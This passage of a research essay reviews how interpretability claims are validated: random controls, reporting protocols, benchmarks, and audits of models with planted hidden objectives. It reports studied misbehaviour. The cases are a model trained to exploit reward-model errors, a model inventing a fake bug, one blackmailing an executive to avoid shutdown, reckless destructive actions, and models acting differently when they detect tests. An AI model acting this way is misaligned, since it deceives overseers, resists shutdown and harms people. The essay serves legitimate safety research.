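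Citations give firmer evidence for the most recent work. Heap and colleagues name the 2018 tests as a precedent, and Korznikov and colleagues' title, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, clearly echoes the original. A citation proves that researchers knew a paper by the time they published, but not that it gave them the idea, since they might have found it while writing up or added it at a reviewer's request. A missing citation proves even less, because researchers can learn a standard from colleagues without knowing where it began. Dated project notes or interviews could show what prompted a particular control, and Olah's statements are a rare example of such testimony.

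### Hendrycks and Hiscott's pessimistic reading

Some critics think the field has learned very little. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott place saliency maps in a series of methods that caused excitement and then disappointed.

- Feature visualization produces images that strongly activate a neuron. Many of the images are hard to interpret, and many neurons respond to several unrelated things.
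- Saliency maps barely changed when researchers randomized layers of the model.
- A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to a clear pattern, but the pattern vanished when researchers used a different set of sentences.
- A months-long study of the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla found neurons involved in one task, but they performed worse when the format of the task changed slightly.
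- SAEs did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

Hendrycks and Hiscott think these methods failed for the same reason. Large models are complex systems, like the weather, and may contain no steps a person could follow. A model's weights take up terabytes, and an explanation has to fit into a person's short-term memory. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, they argue, engineers could probably build a far smaller model that does the same. Any short explanation must therefore leave out unusual cases, which include many of the dangerous ones. They recommend spending less on mechanistic interpretability and assuming that it will not succeed.

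Their essay responds in part to Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who had written a month earlier that researchers might achieve an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. Amodei saw Olah's work as one of the first systematic attempts to open the black box, and thought the conventional belief that nobody could understand these models was already weakening.

The series of disappointments is weaker evidence than it looks that large models are too complex to explain, because the failures have different causes. Hendrycks and Hiscott overgeneralise about saliency maps, since plain gradient and GradCAM maps did change when the weights were randomized. Guided Backpropagation failed because of how it treats negative values, as Nie and colleagues proved. It would fail in a small network too, so its failure is no evidence about the complexity of large models. The Chinchilla study is better evidence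 for Hendrycks and Hiscott's view, because it found a real but incomplete mechanism in a large model after a great deal of work.

The argument about size applies mainly to explanations of a whole model. An auditor may need only a narrow answer, such as whether the model acts differently when the prompt gives a certain year, and that answer can be short however large the model is. The point about unusual cases is harder to dismiss, since SAEs mostly missed the rare directions in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data.

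Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer a more philosophical defence, arguing that neural networks contain implicit explanations which researchers can extract. They define mechanistic interpretability as the search for causal, falsifiable explanations of a model, so a good-looking picture with no testable consequences would not qualify. However, they also say that the approach depends on a conjecture they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Hendrycks and Hiscott likewise say that researchers are assuming there are steps people can grasp. Both sides agree that this is unproven, but they disagree about whether research that relies on it is worthwhile.

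Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to start with patterns across many neurons, an approach called representation engineering. They report using it to make models more honest and harder to attack. These results are useful evidence that the approach can control models, but it may not reveal how they normally work. Makelov and colleagues found that an intervention can change a model's behaviour along a direction the model does not normally use. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, welcomed a 2023 paper on representation engineering that Hendrycks co-wrote, but objected that it ignored about five years of earlier research on the same topics.

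## The evidence now asked of an interpretability claim

In 2025 and 2026, several research groups proposed general standards for interpretability claims, whereas earlier critics had mostly devised a separate test for each method. The most detailed proposal, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using the standard analysis, they found signals in the fish's brain that seemed to track the emotions in the photographs. They had tested many places in the brain without correcting for the number of tests, so some matched by chance.

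### A sentiment probe on a random network

In interpretability, a dead salmon is an explanation that a method produces for a system known to contain no relevant mechanism. *Dead Salmons* gives the example of BERT, a language model, with random weights. The team gave it 300 sentences from film reviews, averaged the activations over each sentence, and looked for positive or negative sentiment in two ways.

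The team correlated sentiment with the main directions of variation at each layer. Some correlations had p < 0.05, but the team did not expect them to survive a correction for the number of tests. They also trained a simple probe on each layer, and it predicted sentiment better than chance. Correcting for the number of tests helps less with the probe result, because even a random network preserves information about which words a review contains, and the probe can use that information to predict sentiment.

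The proposed remedy turns the random control into a statistical test. The researcher runs the same analysis on B randomized networks and calculates

p = (1 + number of randomized networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

If the trained network beats every one of 20 randomized networks, the p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. The team tried the test on three probing tasks, with 100 randomized networks for each.

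| What the probe predicts | Model | Against a simple baseline | Against randomized networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | BERT | Every layer does much better | No layer does significantly better |
| Parts of speech | BERT | Large effects | Only the middle layers do significantly better |
| Latitude and longitude of named places | Pythia-160M | Large effect from the word embeddings alone | The last layers do significantly better |

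A non-significant result does not show that BERT ignores sentiment. The trained network's advantage over the randomized ones grew in the later layers, and the words alone reveal much about a review. The team therefore recommends reporting the size of that advantage.

The test on place names used a different control, which isolated the contribution of the later layers by keeping the trained embeddings and randomizing only the layers above them. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. The random layers lowered this to about 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly. Training had also shaped the embeddings, so the small gain from the later layers does not mean that the model had learned little geography.

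### Four failure modes and six reporting steps

*Dead Salmons* separates four problems that critics often group together.

- Estimation error: the explanation changes with the random seed, the data or the settings, or the researcher ran many tests without a correction.
- Misspecification: even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits the network poorly.
- Non-identifiability: several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
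- Mismatch between measurement and claim: for example, a researcher shows that a probe can read a concept and reports that the network computes it.

The random BERT result combines estimation error with a mismatch. Ordinary statistics can handle estimation error, and random controls catch many mismatches, but neither removes non-identifiability, which the team considers the deepest of the four problems.

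To make the problem precise, the team treats an explanation e as a simplified model that should answer a chosen set of questions about the network. Its risk is

L(e) = average over the questions q of D(the network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

where D measures the error. In the earlier network where A and B each copy the input and either one is enough, the circuit with B alone has a risk of zero if the only question is what the network normally outputs. With two more questions of equal weight, about setting A to 1 and setting B to 1, its risk rises to 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6, because it answers the question about A wrongly whenever the input is 0, which is half the time. The full circuit's risk stays at zero.

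The recommended reporting steps follow from this.

1. State the behaviour and inputs to be explained, the questions the explanation should answer, the kinds of explanation considered and the measure of error.
2. Report how much error remains.
3. Work out whether the evidence singles out one explanation, and report the whole set if it does not.
4. Report uncertainty, for instance by repeating the analysis with other seeds, data or interventions.
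5. Compare the result with controls such as randomized weights, shuffled labels or partly trained networks.
6. State whether the claim is descriptive, predictive, causal or mechanistic, and which alternatives remain open.

Researchers could still choose questions that favour their preferred explanation, but readers would be able to see that choice. The rules exempt exploratory work, studies of what people understand, and systems without a fixed distribution of inputs. I think these exemptions cover the early part of most audits, since an auditor looking for an unknown flaw is exploring, and nobody can fix in advance what users will type. The rules become useful once the auditor suspects a specific mechanism and wants to test it.

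### Guidelines, a protocol and what they require

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) starts from two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory accounts of how a network performed the same task. A third study found that both were partly right, but that they could not be compared because their methods differed.

Lan and colleagues propose a public platform for replications, negative results and criticisms that are too small for a paper. Researchers would draw guidelines from these discussions, as biologists did in 2001 when they agreed on what to report about gene-activity experiments. Software would trace each claim back to its evidence and assumptions, and alert people who follow the claim if an assumption turns out to be false. The sample guidelines include running a method on randomized models, testing it on random samples or the full data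 instead of chosen examples, and using interventions to confirm correlations. Lan and colleagues want the guidelines to be minimal and open to revision, because a study that passes a checklist can look more rigorous than it is. The platform does not yet have a community of users.

Barez and colleagues offer a fuller protocol. The researcher defines the behaviour and the criteria for success, picks baselines, repeats the analysis with different seeds and settings, and scores the method on five dimensions:

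- whether its scores match the effects of interventions
- how much of the behaviour it accounts for
- how stable the findings are
- whether the components are necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour
- whether the explanation helps people predict or repair the model

The researcher then reports all five, including the unfavourable ones. Two of the measures are

necessity = 1 − (performance without the component / normal performance)

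sufficiency = performance with only the component / normal performance

In the network with two copies of the input, A has a necessity of 0 and a sufficiency of 1 when removed nodes are set to zero. A researcher who reported only necessity would call A irrelevant, while one who reported only sufficiency would call it the whole mechanism. The two results together suggest that A has a backup.

Hu and colleagues focus on how researchers infer a mechanism from an experiment. They want researchers to treat even the choice of unit as a hypothesis. For example, someone who finds a neuron that responds to one concept should check whether other neurons carry the same information.

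The table compares the main recommendations.

| Requirement | *Dead Salmons* | Lan and colleagues | Barez and colleagues | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random control | Yes | Yes | Yes, with random directions and components | Not a separate rule |
| Known right answer | Only that a random network contains no mechanism | Not a main guideline | Only the measured effect of an intervention | Not a separate rule |
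| Simpler method to beat | Not a separate rule | Not a main guideline | Yes, including single neurons and supervised probes | Not a separate rule |
| Intervention | For causal claims | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Prediction on new cases | For predictive claims | Yes, on held-out and altered inputs | Yes, including predictions by people | Yes, where rival accounts disagree |
| Stated uncertainty | Yes | Partly, through estimates of each claim's validity | Yes | Not a separate rule |

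The four proposals agree most clearly on interventions. The agreement between Lan's group and Barez's group counts for less because Lan, Oozeer and Barez worked on both papers. None of the four proposals requires a known mechanism in every case, probably because nobody has one for a real language model.

### Objections about cost and usefulness

Barez and colleagues concede that scoring all five dimensions may require too many resources for large studies, and that tests with people are slow and subjective. *Dead Salmons* argues that many controls take little compute. Shuffling labels or rotating a layer's activations at random takes a forward pass or less, and 20 random draws are enough for a p-value below 0.05. This argument is convincing for probes, which train quickly, but weaker for sparse autoencoders (SAEs), because each randomized language model needs a new SAE, so 20 draws would require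 training 20 of them.

Another objection is that the rules have the wrong goal. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which includes Neel Nanda, argued in late 2025 that methods should be judged by their usefulness. According to *Balancing rigor and utility*, a review on LessWrong, the team wanted researchers to rely less on reverse-engineering and to test their tools on proxy tasks, measurable tasks that stand in for a safety goal.

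The review agrees with most of this. It cites a result in which subtracting a direction associated with awareness of being tested raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's misalignment score from 0% to 8%, and it treats the higher score as more believable. But nobody knows the true rate, and without a comparison with other directions of the same size, the score may have risen only because the edit damaged the model. The higher score could fit expectations and still be wrong, as Jacovi and Goldberg pointed out about explanations.

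*Balancing rigor and utility* objects instead that the proposal does not explain how a researcher would notice when a proxy task had stopped tracking the safety goal. Lan and colleagues make a related point about steering, that someone still has to define what it means for a model to steer well and check whether the benchmark resembles real use. *Dead Salmons* adds that a usefulness test without a control or an error estimate can also produce spurious results.

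I think usefulness is enough when people can check the outcome directly. If a monitor catches known attacks more reliably than other monitors, its users may not need to know which mechanism it detects. This kind of check isn't possible for a claim that a model has no hidden objective, because there is no outcome to observe until something goes wrong.

### Benchmarks with known answers

Some benchmarks supply known answers that real models lack, though the kind of answer differs between benchmarks. *InterpBench*, which Rohan Gupta and colleagues released in 2024, contains small transformers that the team trained to implement chosen circuits, so a tester can compare a proposed circuit with the intended one, component by component. However, these networks are semi-synthetic, and a circuit that researchers designed may be tidier than one that ordinary training produces.

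The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), by Mueller and colleagues (2025), uses standard tasks to compare methods for finding circuits and for locating variables inside a model. According to Barez and colleagues, it combines faithfulness scores across tasks, so circuits are usually judged by interventions rather than against a complete map of the mechanism. Mueller and colleagues found that SAE latents were no better than ordinary neurons for locating variables. A supervised search for directions did best, though it had the advantage of being given the target variable.

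SAEBench combines reconstruction scores with practical tasks, such as removing gender bias by editing latents. The tester knows which concept each task involves but not which directions the model uses to represent it. Karvonen and colleagues (2025), who developed it, found that better scores on the usual measures did not reliably improve performance on the practical tasks, which fits the later results with random controls. A high score on MIB or SAEBench is evidence that a method is good at the task tested, but weaker evidence that it has recovered the model's own units. *InterpBench* can test recovery directly, but only in models built for the purpose.

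### Audits of models with planted objectives

A planted objective comes closer to the problem that worries alignment researchers. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues taught a model about errors in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training, and then trained it to exploit some of them. The model also exploited errors it had not been trained to exploit.

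Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how Marks's group had trained it. Three found the objective, using methods that included SAEs, attacks on the model's behaviour and searches of its training data. The fourth, which had no access to the weights or the training data, did not. This is much stronger evidence than a demonstration on a flaw the investigators already know about. It does not show how much interpretability contributed, though, because the successful teams could also use the other methods.

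*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) tested a new method, the Jacobian lens, on two models with planted objectives. The lens turns an activation into a ranked list of words that the model is disposed to produce, now or later. In a model trained to please biased reward models, the list included "reward" and "bias". In a model disposed to write malicious code, it included "secretly" and "trick". These words appeared on ordinary prompts where the models' outputs gave no sign of a problem.

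Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. Casper and colleagues had already warned that image models learn planted triggers unusually strongly. Marks and colleagues' model had also learned about the errors explicitly, so it probably represented them as concepts that people have words for. A flaw that emerges gradually from ordinary training might not match any such concept.

An experiment by Gurnee and colleagues shows that a model can use information without passing it through the directions that the lens reads. They gave a model a passage in Spanish and replaced the lens direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Gurnee and colleagues accept that a well-practised harmful behaviour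 might also bypass the directions that the lens reads.

They also applied the lens to misbehaviour that nobody had planted. In one audit, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in some code and decided to invent one. "Panic" appeared in the lens when it decided this, and "fake" appeared before it had written anything about deception. This is encouraging, but the auditors already knew from the transcript what the model did, so they knew which words would be meaningful.

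The dead salmon study's problem of multiple comparisons can recur here. Gurnee and colleagues report results on 25 layers of the model, so the top ten words at each layer and position of a 1,000-token transcript make 250,000 entries. A reader looking for something sinister among them may well find it. A fairer test would fix the list of suspicious words beforehand and count them in harmless transcripts too. Gurnee and colleagues did something like this in another experiment, where they told the model to think about a named topic while copying an unrelated sentence. The topic appeared in the lens in a substantial share of trials, and almost never without the instruction.

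### Two documents from one laboratory

Gurnee and colleagues' study and Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) can also serve as a check on current practice. A system card is a developer's report on a model's capabilities and safety tests. Because there are only two documents and both come from Anthropic, they don't show how often other laboratories meet the same standards.

The Jacobian lens is a descendant of the gradient methods. For each layer it uses the matrix

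J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t)

where h(t) is the layer's activation at position t, and h_final(t′) is the last layer's activation at the same position or a later one. The average covers all such pairs of positions in 1,000 texts. Multiplying an activation by J, and then by the matrix that normally converts the last layer into word scores, gives the ranked list. On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list includes "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

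The table records the evidence in the study and in the card's result on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. A dash leaves open whether the card includes the check.

| Requirement | Gurnee and colleagues | Opus 4.6 system card, evaluation awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Random control | Random directions and random attention heads | – |
| Known right answer | Questions with known intermediate steps; two models with planted objectives | – |
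| Simpler method to beat | Two earlier lenses | – |
| Intervention | Swapping and removing directions | Inhibiting representations of being tested |
| Prediction on new cases | Yes, including an effect of a new kind of training | A possible change in behaviour after release, not yet tested |
| Stated uncertainty | 95% intervals for several results | Two competing interpretations |

The study's interventions are its strongest evidence. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the model's answer from 8 to 6, and similar swaps produced the expected answer on 70% of 50 questions for Claude Sonnet 4.5. For a set of 90 questions, Gurnee and colleagues built a representation of each intermediate step without using the lens, then split each one into a part the lens can read and a remainder. The readable part accounted for only about 10% to 15% of the variation, but swapping it changed 61% of the answers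 as expected. Swapping the remainder changed 28%, or only 6% when the researchers stopped it from influencing the readable part.

They also report failures. When they replaced one concept with another across 16 kinds of question, the model gave the expected answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the change. They found the logit lens, a simpler method that skips J, quite useful in practice and only somewhat less reliable than their own.

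The random controls show that the chosen directions and heads matter more than random ones within the trained model. For example, removing 1% of the attention heads, chosen because they relay the lens directions, cut the rate at which the model reported an artificially inserted thought from 0.54 to 0.09, while removing as many random heads did not reduce it. This control differs from Adebayo and colleagues' test, which would compare the lens's output for trained and randomized weights.

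The experiment closest to an audit used a scenario in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation". After that, 3% of the model's replies mentioned that it was in a test, down from 71%, and 13 of 180 replies attempted blackmail, up from none. If the replies were independent, a 95% interval for the blackmail rate would run from about 4% to 12%, but they came from only six prompts, so the real uncertainty is larger. The team also picked the words from the lens's output on those same prompts, so new scenarios would be a stricter test.

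The study also had some outside scrutiny. Anthropic invited responses from several experts and introduced them in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Two of the experts, Dehaene and Naccache (2026), write in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that the report was still changing in May and June, partly because of their questions. This resembles the continuous reviewing that Lan and colleagues want, except that Anthropic chose the reviewers.

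In the system card, which has a more practical aim, Anthropic describes attribution graphs, SAE latents and activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about activations) as tools it experimented with while investigating the model's behaviour. A tool that only suggests what to investigate needs less validation, because other evidence can confirm or refute the suggestion.

Some conclusions in system cards depend more heavily on interpretability. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5 (2026) reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions for a user, and that interpretability analyses indicate it is aware that these actions are transgressive. An active representation of wrongdoing is not enough to support that claim, because a model can represent something without using it. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* similarly argues that some of that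 card's reassuring verdicts are more confident than the methods justify, though it does not conclude that the model is unsafe.

The Opus 4.6 card is more cautious about evaluation awareness. It reports, in a passage quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude Opus 4.6*, that inhibiting the relevant representations modestly increased cooperation with harmful instructions and had little effect on most other tests. The model may behave better when it suspects a test, and so may be more willing to help with misuse after release. Alternatively, asking whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case the same protection would work after release. Mowshowitz thinks it should not be hard to find out which is right. A tester could collect harmful requests from ordinary use that show no sign of being a test, then check whether the representations are active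 on those requests and whether inhibiting the representations makes the model more compliant.
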